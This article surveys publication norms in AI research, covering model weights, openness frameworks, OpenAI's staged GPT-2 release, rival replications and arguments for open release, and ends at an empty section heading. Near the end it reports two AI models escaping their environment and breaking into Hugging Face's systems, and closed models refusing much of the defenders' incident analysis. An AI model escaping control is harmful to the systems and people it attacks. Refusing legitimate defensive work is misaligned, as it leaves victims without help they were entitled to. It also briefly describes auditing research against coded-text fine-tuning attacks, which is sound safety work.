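# Publication norms in AI research: whether to release code and models, and what withholding can achieve

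## What AI researchers release, and the norm of openness

Publication norms in artificial intelligence (AI) research are researchers' shared expectations about what to publish, when, to whom and in what form. Researchers customarily post their papers where anyone can read them for free, and many also post their code, data and finished AI systems. Since 2019 they have argued over whether to withhold some of this, because other people could use it to do harm, such as by spreading disinformation or breaking into computers. Some want release to stay the default, others would withhold selected results, and still others would let people use a system without giving them a copy.

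### The artefacts

Most current AI research concerns models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer has adjusted while working through large amounts of data. Researchers call this process training. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the field and describes the usual project. The researchers change something in a familiar training method, train a model, and compare its scores with those of similar models on standard tests such as reading comprehension or image recognition. At the end they have a paper, the code that ran the experiment, the data and the trained model, and they can share any of these without the others.

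The paper is typically around eight pages at the main conferences. It explains the change, gives some argument for why it works and reports the scores. A competent reader can learn the idea from it and try to implement it, but the paper contains no code or model to run.

The training code is the program that produced the model. Shevlane compares it to a biologist's lab notebook, because it lets other researchers repeat the experiment without guessing at the details that an eight-page paper leaves out. What others can do with the code depends on how it is written. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, points out that code for training on a single graphics processor has much lower potential for misuse than code that scales up easily to hundreds of them.

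Training data are the texts, images or other examples the model learned from. Anyone who has them can check them for errors and biases, or train a different and perhaps more powerful model on them. Most projects use public datasets, and AI researchers expect colleagues who build their own to share them. Shevlane notes that Google and Facebook still keep some datasets in-house. One is JFT-300M, Google's collection of labelled images.

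Training produces a model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. A large model has billions of them. To release a model, a researcher uploads the weights and the code that defines the network's structure. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and change the model without further help from the people who trained it.

A working tool lets outsiders use the model, for example through a website or a program they install. Many tools use an application programming interface (API), through which the user's software sends requests to a model on the developer's computers and gets back answers. The user needs little knowledge of machine learning and receives none of the model's parts.

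A trained model is roughly code plus data plus computing power. Someone who has only the paper must write the code, collect the data and pay for the computing, while someone who has the code and data must still pay for the computing. The price varies enormously. Shevlane writes that in some cases it is easy to train a close copy of the model from the published code, while in others the computation takes many weeks and costs thousands of dollars or more. For GPT-3, a language model OpenAI presented in 2020, Shevlane cites an estimate of about $5 million. When training is that expensive, very few people can check the result with the code alone, and the field generally expects researchers to release the weights as well. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. This is why the dispute over withholding is much more about weights than about papers.

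### Open-weight, open-source and API-only models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training code and data are public. An open-source model comes with its weights, code and enough information about its data for others to study, change and rebuild it. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such systems, classifies current models by how open they are. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM are open-weight. EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM are open-source. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are available only through an API, though OpenAI published the weights of a separate model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between open-weight and open-source because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their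 training data.

How a model is released determines what a recipient can do with it and what the developer can still prevent. A person with the weights can adapt the model and run it privately, and the developer cannot take the copy back or see what the person does with it. If the developer provides access through an API instead, it can monitor requests, limit their number or close a user's account.

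A model's weights alone do not show how it was made. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) therefore grades releases in three classes, based on which of 17 components they include. The lowest class requires the network's structure, the final weights and some documentation, which is enough to study, modify and redistribute a model but not to reproduce it or confirm everything its makers claim. The middle class adds the training and testing code, so that outsiders can check some of those claims and fix faults. The top class also requires the datasets and the weights saved at intermediate points in training, which let others follow the model's development from the beginning. White and colleagues found that most releases stopped at the structure and the final weights.

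People disagree about whether a model with a restrictive licence counts as open. Lambert lists BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience collaboration, as "fully open" because its weights, data and code are all public. White and colleagues refuse to call it open because its licence restricts what people may do with it. They also criticise "openwashing", which means advertising a model as open source despite restrictive terms or missing parts. Licence terms varied widely by October 2026. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. According to Lambert, courts have tested few of these conditions. The Partnership on AI concedes that usage terms may not deter malicious users.

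Two common ways to build on someone else's model are fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change how it behaves, and anyone who has the weights can do it without asking the model's developer. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and API access can be enough to do it. White and colleagues report that some developers forbid distillation in their licences.

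### What keeps the field open

AI researchers release their work mainly because of custom and career incentives. They publish mostly at conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the most prestigious general ones. Other researchers review each submitted paper for scientific merit, and the conference puts the accepted papers on its web page. Many authors also post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive that does not wait for peer review, and the conferences generally tolerate this.

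After publication, nobody owns the ideas in a paper. Anyone may build on them, and the authors can demand only a citation. They can apply for a patent, as company laboratories sometimes do, but the practice is not widespread. In return for publishing, researchers get citations and conference acceptances, which matter a lot to their careers. Shevlane quotes a job advertisement from Facebook's AI laboratory seeking candidates with first-author papers at the big conferences. Both companies and universities consider publications when they decide on promotions. Researchers also plan their working year around submission deadlines.

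Withholding a result can hurt a researcher's career. The Partnership on AI gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a scientist who holds back a discovery for fear of misuse loses the credit for it. In the other, a talented newcomer turns down careful employers because publishing everything is better for a career. The pressure behind these cases is familiar in the field. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (Partnership on AI, 2021) describes researchers hurrying to publish before their rivals and to add to their publication counts.

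AI researchers increasingly share code as well as papers. They upload their code and models to repositories such as GitHub and link to them from the paper, which reviewers look on favourably. NeurIPS asks authors to submit code when a main contribution rests on an experiment, though under its 2021 policy this was best practice rather than a strict requirement.

Companies took part in all this more than outsiders may expect. Google's AI research group had 178 papers at NeurIPS in 2020, more than any university group, and Microsoft had 95. Shevlane found the company laboratories surprisingly academic, with staff often free of pressure to work on products, and admits to having no strong answer for why the companies paid for it. They may have wanted prestige, or they may have been waiting for AI to become more commercially valuable, at which point they would behave less like universities. Their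 motives matter because companies train an especially high proportion of the largest models, so the openness of those models has always depended on business decisions.

In 2018, AI researchers boycotted *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal, because it would put its papers behind a subscription. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the backlash as evidence of how strong the norm of openness was. The boycott is good evidence that researchers supported free access to papers, but a researcher could support that without believing that every laboratory must release its models' weights.

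Full release was never universal in practice. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or laboratories always publish systems that others can run, and that many papers appear without the models, data and code needed to replicate them easily. The reasons were often practical or commercial, since preparing code for others takes time and a laboratory planning a follow-up paper may want to keep its advantage. By 2019 Google had also stated that it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it. People who later proposed withholding work for safety were therefore adding a new reason to an existing practice, which weakens the charge that they were breaking a consistent tradition of openness. The existing practice does not show that the new reason is a good one, and Whittlestone and Ovadya warn against using existing habits to justify less openness.

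### Publication norms and knowledge-control regimes

The Partnership on AI began a project on publication norms around this time, and its description is the closest thing to a standard definition. Partnership on AI's *Research, Publications & Initiatives* presents the issue as "when and how to publish novel research" to get the most benefit while limiting harm. The Partnership's 2021 white paper counts preprints, blog posts and open-source code as publication too. The definition includes a goal, so it describes the norms the Partnership would like to see. The norms that researchers inherited serve other purposes, including credit, speed and the checking of results.

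Shevlane borrows a more neutral idea, the "knowledge-control regime", from *Reordering Life* (2017), Stephen Hilgartner's study of the Human Genome Project. Such a regime sorts people, places and objects into categories and "allocates entitlements and burdens pertaining to knowledge". Examples include patents, military classification and the confidentiality between therapist and patient. Law or informal habit can create these regimes. Some restrict knowledge, while others spread it.

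Hilgartner analyses a regime using distinctions from the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld. A right held by one person places a matching duty on someone else, while a privilege is a freedom to do something that others have no right to stop. In the case of an AI conference paper, the authors have a right to be cited, and their readers have a duty to cite them. Readers also have the privilege of using the idea for any purpose, so an author who comes to regret an application of the work has no remedy within this regime.

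Shevlane's main observation about the system before 2019 is that nothing in the allocation referred to risk. Reviewers asked whether a model performed as its authors said and whether they had cited the relevant literature. Those questions suit a science that produces descriptions, such as a zoologist's photographs of a new species of beetle. AI researchers share their models in much the same way, but a recipient can put a model to work. Shevlane writes that AI systems travel with "diplomatic immunity", because people receive them first as scientific objects and only later, if at all, as hazards. The comparison is fair for weights and working tools, but it fits less well for the ordinary paper, which a recipient must still turn into a system at some expense.

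### The question raised in 2018

In February 2018 a large group of researchers from inside and outside the field published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might exploit AI. It listed "different openness models" among its research priorities. It acknowledged that the prevailing norms strongly favoured openness, which had helped researchers build on each other's work. But sharing every new capability by default also gave malicious actors stronger tools. There was a precedent for delay in computer security, where people who find a flaw in important software keep it quiet until the developers have had a chance to repair it. When AI researchers held results back at all, they usually did so to protect intellectual property or to avoid losing a future result to a competitor.

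The report proposed several mechanisms for study. Researchers in sensitive areas might assess the risks of a result before publishing it. Trusted organisations might share some findings, such as those from offensive security research, only among themselves. A central provider might sell the use of a capability without revealing its technical details, an early form of what later writers called structured access. The authors doubted that this last arrangement would hold indefinitely, as computing power, data and expertise spread to more people. They also thought that limiting the spread of code could not fully prevent misuse by itself, since compliance would be imperfect and well-resourced attackers could steal what they wanted. They expected it to work better against less capable attackers, and only in combination with other defences.

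They also recognized that companies might cite misuse when their real concern was competition, and asked anyone who reduced openness to give reasons in public. The report recommended no particular restriction. Its authors disagreed on many points and said they wanted to start a discussion.

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, took a position the same year in its Charter, a statement of the principles it meant to follow. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research, but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected the sharing of safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The Charter gave no criteria for telling which results belonged on which side, and no date. (heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since rewritten its principles.)

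AI researchers face the question of whether to delay or withhold some results for the sake of public safety, and if so, which ones. OpenAI had to answer it in February 2019 for a language model called GPT-2.

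## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and declined to release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that GPT-2 had been trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. A user types an opening and the model continues it. GPT-2 continued two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes with a news story about their discovery, which included a biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. A good sample usually took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit. The model did badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

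### What OpenAI withheld, and why

OpenAI had trained four versions of GPT-2 with different numbers of parameters. In February it published a paper, the code for generating text and the smallest model. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the largest model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

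In the announcement, OpenAI committed only to discussing the strategy again in six months. It did not promise to release the rest, and it admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. In May it began to call the approach a staged release, meaning that it would release the models one at a time and study the effects of each before releasing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report, gives the timetable.

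| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the model released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Final report and a stronger detector |

(OpenAI's earlier posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures are in circulation.)

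OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 partly because it feared misuse and partly to influence publication norms. Shevlane interviewed a senior member of OpenAI, under the pseudonym Cameron, who remembered colleagues saying in 2018 that the model should not come out before the American midterm elections. That winter, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May and alarmed colleagues by posting the results. But Cameron also called the decision "a symbolic thing". OpenAI's staff expected publication norms to matter a great deal within about five years, and thought the field would not be ready unless somebody broke with the default early. The timing was partly a response to Google, whose researchers had just listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related system. Cameron concluded that other laboratories would soon start discussing the same capability, and wanted OpenAI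 to frame the discussion first.

The delay should be judged separately against each of its two motives. It could work as protection only if nobody else released a similar model, but it could succeed as a precedent even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI shared the larger models with research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. A partner could use the model only for an approved project, and had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. Solaiman and colleagues describe extensive negotiation over these agreements, which helps explain why there were so few.

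At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave the three larger versions of the model the opening of a *New York Times* article to continue, and picked the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models reached about 75%, which was statistically similar to the real articles. Because a person had chosen the samples, these results showed the models at their best. In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain used an automatic filter instead and scored the stories for clarity, accuracy and believability. OpenAI's November announcement gave credibility scores out of ten of 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away.

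OpenAI treated the small increase in score, from 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model to 6.91 for the full model, as a reason to release the full model, since the smaller one was already public. The scores also cast some doubt on the value of the delay, because the model that anyone could download from May already scored fairly close to the full model.

Detection gave mixed results. OpenAI fine-tuned a separate language model to recognise GPT-2's writing, and it identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. However, half the test passages came from GPT-2, and the share in ordinary internet traffic would be very different. If one post in a hundred came from a machine, and the detector erred on 5% of each kind, about five in every six posts it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI thought 95% too low for a detector used alone and recommended adding other evidence, such as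 how quickly an account produces text or how many accounts share an internet address. Accuracy also depended on the method used to select words when generating the text. A detector trained on one method's output could do little better than chance on another's.

Researchers at Middlebury's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist material: white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist texts and Marxist-Leninist texts. They had each version complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then compared the vocabulary and topics of about 50 outputs. The outputs mostly matched the ideology of the training texts, though one from the white supremacist version called for an assault on Christianity. An existing detector missed most of the output, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a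 few flagged texts from one group would be grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that someone with a collection of manifestos could mass-produce passable imitations, but it did not test whether the imitations would persuade anyone.

OpenAI also monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but they had no code or working plans and seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of GPT-2's announcement. They acknowledged that such monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals. The full model was also unavailable for most of the period. OpenAI's November report that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" was therefore equally consistent with the delay having worked and with OpenAI having overestimated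 the danger.

### The rival models

The first serious rival to GPT-2, Grover, appeared in late May. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had built it in a project that took about two months. Grover was the same type of model as GPT-2, trained on news articles so that it could write fake ones. The user supplied a headline and a web address, which made the output easier to direct than GPT-2's. Human raters found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

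Grover's team partly followed OpenAI's example. They held back their largest generator from public download because Zellers had heard other researchers call such models dangerous and did not want to "rub people the wrong way". But they published the training code, and Zellers sent the largest model to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. Shevlane considers this procedure very insecure. Zellers believed that it was more dangerous to keep models from researchers, who could use them to build defences, than to share them, and Grover could detect its own output with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues answered that releasing a generator also enables misuse. They had also found that their best detector came from a model not designed to write text, which counted against the Grover team's view that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself. In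 September, Grover's team released the largest model to everyone, saying that similar models were by then public.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he promised to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google had lent him the computing power, which he valued at about $43,000. He estimated that the code OpenAI had already published was 80% of what he needed.

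Leahy emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, who told him about Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risk more seriously afterwards but still meant to publish. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. The researcher conceded that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that the developers of later, more powerful systems would need time to make them safe and should not feel pushed to hurry. The researcher saw OpenAI's delay as an early step towards a norm of caution, which releasing a copy would weaken. Leahy reversed his position at once because he did not want to become famous as the first person who refused to cooperate.

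Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was poor. In his *Addendum*, he reported a perplexity of 43.79 on one set of Wikipedia articles, against GPT-2's 18.67. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The gap was wider on two other tests. He doubted that his model wrote as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still kept it private, partly because someone might have used it to build a better one more quickly. Withholding it did little to prolong the delay, whatever effect it had on the norm.

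On 22 August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a working copy of the full GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model they called OpenGPT-2. It scored slightly worse than the original on most tests and better than the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had just published. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if two students with no experience of language modelling could do this, an overwhelming number of others could too. The students had adapted Grover's training code, so the Grover team's partial release helped to undo OpenAI's. They rebuilt the training data as OpenAI had, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that their dataset was being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month.

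The project used $500,000 of free computing from Google, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted. The students trained ten models, and the first was the best. They estimated that a single run cost about $50,000. Gokaslan thought that somebody willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000.

In September, Salesforce, a business software company, undermined the delay by releasing CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. CTRL's users could specify the style they wanted, including that of a Reddit page devoted to conspiracy theories, whereas critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists. CTRL's developers asked users not to promote violence or hate with it, but conceded that the request had no legal force. They argued that release would help others reproduce the work and fight misuse, and that scientists could not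 be relied on to restrain themselves.

Salesforce also reported that experts at the Partnership on AI had carried out a review before release. A member of the Partnership's staff told Shevlane that they had only supplied a list of questions, such as why the researchers might, in a year's time, regret publishing, and had not recommended release. Salesforce answered the questions privately and would not show Shevlane the answers.

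### Why Google supplied the computing

Grover, Leahy's model, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL all ran on Google's cloud computers. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents them out. Programmers have to write code for a model this large to suit a particular kind of chip, so anyone who builds on a model made for TPUs will find it easiest to keep renting them. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for TPUs, because training it on other chips at first took much more code. When Google's team gave the Brown students computing power, it asked them to release the model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had drawn too much attention.

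This explanation comes from someone who received the computing, not from Google, and Leahy's own theory was that somebody on the team found it funny. Nvidia, a chip company, made the commercial explanation more plausible when it published code in August for training an even larger model, with 8.3 billion parameters, on its own processors. A laboratory that wants to slow replication has to consider that some firms profit from it.

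### Companies that followed OpenAI

Nvidia did not release the weights of that model, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. Hugging Face, a company publicly committed to open-source AI, trained its own GPT-2 and promised not to release a bigger version before OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, also matched OpenAI's schedule. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters for a study of detection and did not release it. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, saw such decisions as a sign that OpenAI was already changing the field's behaviour, whether or not GPT-2 had been dangerous enough to withhold.

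Few of these companies seem to have been persuaded of the danger. AI21 said publicly that people exaggerated the risk of fake news, and that it was following OpenAI out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to outpace OpenAI after borrowing so much from it, and that they expected the full model soon anyway. Companies give up little by waiting a few months out of courtesy, but they might not wait longer, or hold back a model that competitors could sell.

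Shevlane thinks companies found it easier to hold back than universities did because managers can review a paper and block its publication, and because large companies employ lawyers and press officers who worry about the risks of release. Google and Microsoft both withheld the weights of large language models in early 2020. OpenAI had already released all of GPT-2 by then, so these companies were no longer following its timetable, but they had apparently kept the habit of asking about risk.

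### Hype, access and novelty

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to generate publicity. Headlines such as the World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous* (2019) added to the hostility. Some researchers feared that exaggerated claims would lead to disappointment and lost funding. Others noted that OpenAI was moving away from its non-profit status at the time and needed investors. OpenAI also had defenders, including The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which answered a public appeal for the weights.

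OpenAI's staff did not deny that they sought attention. A member of the policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, said that AI researchers had to be part of any answer about publishing but were not obviously the people who could solve the whole problem of misuse. On that view, a warning had to reach governments and the public, though OpenAI could have included more evidence with it.

In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to how OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, but took no position on whether withholding it was right. A few journalists had tried the model before other scientists could, and one resulting article told readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse". OpenAI had published a list of general dangers instead of a rigorous assessment. EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security,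 where secrecy lasts only until developers fix the flaw. Developers could not fix the public's credulity, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics the full model and warned that its example would encourage other companies to close their research.

The May announcement partly answered the complaint about dates, and the final report supplied much of the missing analysis. The complaint about access was harder to meet. OpenAI held that every additional partner raised the chance of a leak. Robin added that the hardest questions were about society, such as how someone might use the model to topple a government in East Africa, and that disinformation experts knew more about these questions than AI researchers did.

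That is a fair reason to consult disinformation experts, but it does not explain why so few people of any discipline were given access. In April one of Cameron's colleagues had pointed out that OpenAI was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions. Refusing access also led some researchers to build rival models. Zellers's group had applied for access, but OpenAI offered them a demonstration version of one of the smaller models, without the weights or any control over how it selected words, so they built Grover instead. The Brown students had also originally wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it.

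The complaint about novelty illustrates what Shevlane calls the identification problem. A laboratory that delays releasing a model must point to a capability that is dangerous and that others do not already have. AI advances through thousands of small papers, so it is hard to say which one introduces such a capability. After the announcement, one researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8, "so it's dangerous now". The best perplexity on that test, which uses Wikipedia articles, had indeed fallen from 18.3 to 17.48. On another of OpenAI's tests, built from passages of fiction, it fell from 99 to 8.6. The size of the advance depended on the test, and neither test measured how well a model writes fake news. Cameron based his judgement that GPT-2 was a "very significant qualitative advance" on reading samples.

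A laboratory that calls its own model new and dangerous is also claiming credit for it, which rivals resent. Focusing on what is new about a model also narrows the discussion of its risks. GPT-2 could have helped a government sort through intercepted messages, but so could BERT, which Google had released in 2018. OpenAI therefore had little reason to withhold GPT-2 over that risk, and talked about text generation instead.

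### How much delay OpenAI got

Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success, because about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. Grover's largest model was available by email a little under four months after the announcement, OpenGPT-2 after six months, and CTRL after seven. OpenAI waited nearly nine months to release the full GPT-2, and Cameron admitted that the copies influenced the decision.

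The estimate is a reasonable measure of the delay, since publishing the full model in February would have meant none. But it applies mainly to people without much skill or money. OpenAI conceded in its first announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model, and Solaiman and colleagues thought the process had mostly affected the low and middle ranks of potential attackers. A well-funded agency could have trained its own copy in the spring.

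The staged release delayed weaker attackers by a few months, though they showed little sign of wanting the model. Researchers used those months to produce the Cornell and Middlebury studies and better detectors. The release was somewhat more effective as a precedent, since several companies that doubted the danger still waited. The plan's weakest point was coordination. Grover's team, the Brown students and Salesforce all released models without first discussing the release with OpenAI's policy staff, and Solaiman and colleagues report that they mostly could not find out how far other groups had got.

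In 2024, Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, compared the decision to a financial trade in which one is right about what will happen but wrong about when, in a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). In another extract, in *gpt2 five years on*, the lesson he drew for policy was to argue for a few measures that would be good in any future, rather than bet on a confident forecast of one particular danger.

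## The case for releasing code and models by default

Supporters of release by default think researchers should publish their code and models unless someone can show that a particular release is too dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should likewise permit powerful open models, restricting one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce.

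Supporters of releasing code and models by default make four main arguments. They say release lets other researchers check and reproduce published results, lets outsiders study a model's flaws and build defences, and lets researchers and small firms build on the work without asking permission. They also say it prevents a small group from controlling the technology. These arguments require the release of different artefacts, so a laboratory could accept one of them in full and still keep its weights private.

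### Zellers and Socher in 2019

Rowan Zellers defended his team's release of Grover, a fake-news generator, in *Why We Released Grover*, an article in The Gradient. By then he had sent the largest version to more than 30 research teams. He argued that Grover was not very dangerous, that a serious attacker could build something better, and that researchers needed the weights to develop defences.

Zellers thought the danger was small partly because software could spot the output. Grover could recognise its own articles, and it could also recognise GPT-2's with 96% accuracy without being trained on them. He also expected that directing the model would take propagandists a lot of labour, because they need articles that stay on message and have a suitable headline, date and list of authors. But human raters had trusted Grover's propaganda, so detection reduces the danger only where somebody runs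 the detector.

The largest Grover model cost $35,000 to train. Zellers reasoned that real propagandists had far more money and would train a bigger model instead of using his, so defenders had to prepare for that bigger model. He borrowed the idea of threat modelling from computer security, where researchers study the attacks an adversary might use, and thought the strongest available generator was the best stand-in for the threat. He considered letting researchers query Grover without seeing its weights, but expected this either to fail to prevent misuse or to hamper the research.

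Grover posed little danger and was cheap to replicate in 2019, but the same might not be true of a later, more expensive model. The argument about defence applies more widely, to any model for which an attacker could obtain an equivalent.

Salesforce released its language model CTRL in September 2019, after consulting outside members of its ethics council. The paper, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), gave an email address for monitoring the model's use. In *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, the company compared the release to information security research, where people need access to tools to expose malicious uses and guard against them. It also hoped that CTRL would advance the detection of machine-written text. Zellers gave much the same reason for release, though he vetted the people who received his largest model.

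### Checking and reproducing results

Other researchers need the training code and data to reproduce a result. To check whether a new training method works, they have to train one model with it and another without it. With only the finished weights, they can rerun the tests and confirm the scores, but they cannot tell whether the model scored well because the method works or because its training data included the test questions.

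James Landay, who directs the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), sees releasing weights as progress but calls it only "open distribution". In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he asks companies to also release the code, the tools and the training data, or at least an account of the data that outsiders can audit. Without these, he argues, researchers cannot study how the data shape a model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly the model represents different groups.

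Stella Biderman has made the same case partly by building the models that researchers lacked. She leads EleutherAI, a research group that Connor Leahy helped to found the year after he decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. Lambert lists its Pythia models, from April 2023, among the key open models for research. Biderman and her colleagues trained a family of models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on public data in the same order, and published 154 saved copies of each from different points in training. They could then test whether a model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears late in training. The position made little difference, so a developer cannot keep sensitive text from being memorised simply by placing it early. The test required weights from throughout training and a record of which text was used at each point, which neither an API nor the final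 weights would have provided.

Few companies release as much as this argument requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source.

### Studying flaws and building defences

A researcher outside the company can find many flaws through an API by sending a model thousands of requests and recording where its answers go wrong. But the researcher needs the weights to study how the model produces those answers. Having the weights makes it possible to watch the numbers inside the network as it works, change some of them to see what happens, or train the model further. A downloaded copy also stays the same, whereas a company can replace the model behind an API in the middle of a study.

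In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out what a model had learned during fine-tuning, including things its trainer might have hidden. They fine-tuned many copies of a base model, each with a different behaviour that they had chosen. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model, to make every copy state what it had learned. The adapter also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways. It achieved the best results so far on an existing test of auditing methods, and it detected attacks that use coded text to get harmful training past a company's fine-tuning service.

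Shenoy and colleagues published this on Anthropic's alignment research blog. Anthropic's staff could do such work on the company's own closed models, but researchers elsewhere could not. Those outside researchers can repeat this experiment because the team released its code and fine-tuned models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* is most concerned with AI systems taking control from people, yet it still counts faster safety research as a benefit of open weights, because safety research gains somewhat more from them than other work does.

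Defenders may also need a model that does not refuse to help. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The staff then turned to an open model, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The case is good evidence that a closed model's safeguards can obstruct the victims of an attack, but weaker evidence for publishing weights, since a company could instead give vetted defenders a less restricted version.

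### Building without permission

People who want to adapt a model need its weights and a licence that allows their intended use. They can then fine-tune the model on private records without sending those records to another company. In 2019, EFF pointed to Google's language model BERT. Less than six months after its release, BERT had led to a great deal of new research on language understanding, much of it by people with no connection to Google.

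Mozilla gives more recent cases of people who built what they needed without asking anyone. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone, even without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released the weights, data and training code. Since it trained its own model, the consortium presumably gained more from published methods than from anyone else's weights.

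A user of an API depends on the company that runs it and on that company's government. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026. Landay cites this as a preview of how governments could use access to closed models as a bargaining chip. If the models had been released for download, nobody could have switched off the copies users already had.

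This argument holds even if open models trail the best closed ones, since a small firm can sort its customer emails with a model that is several months old. Mozilla reported that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on an index kept by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, were closed and the next four were open. It put the best open model three points behind the leader, at 60% of the price. By mid-October, *Media Monitor* reports, the top eight were all closed and open models were a few months behind. Lambert told Turing Post that he did not expect open models ever to catch up, and that a race was the wrong way to think about them.

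### Keeping control out of a few hands

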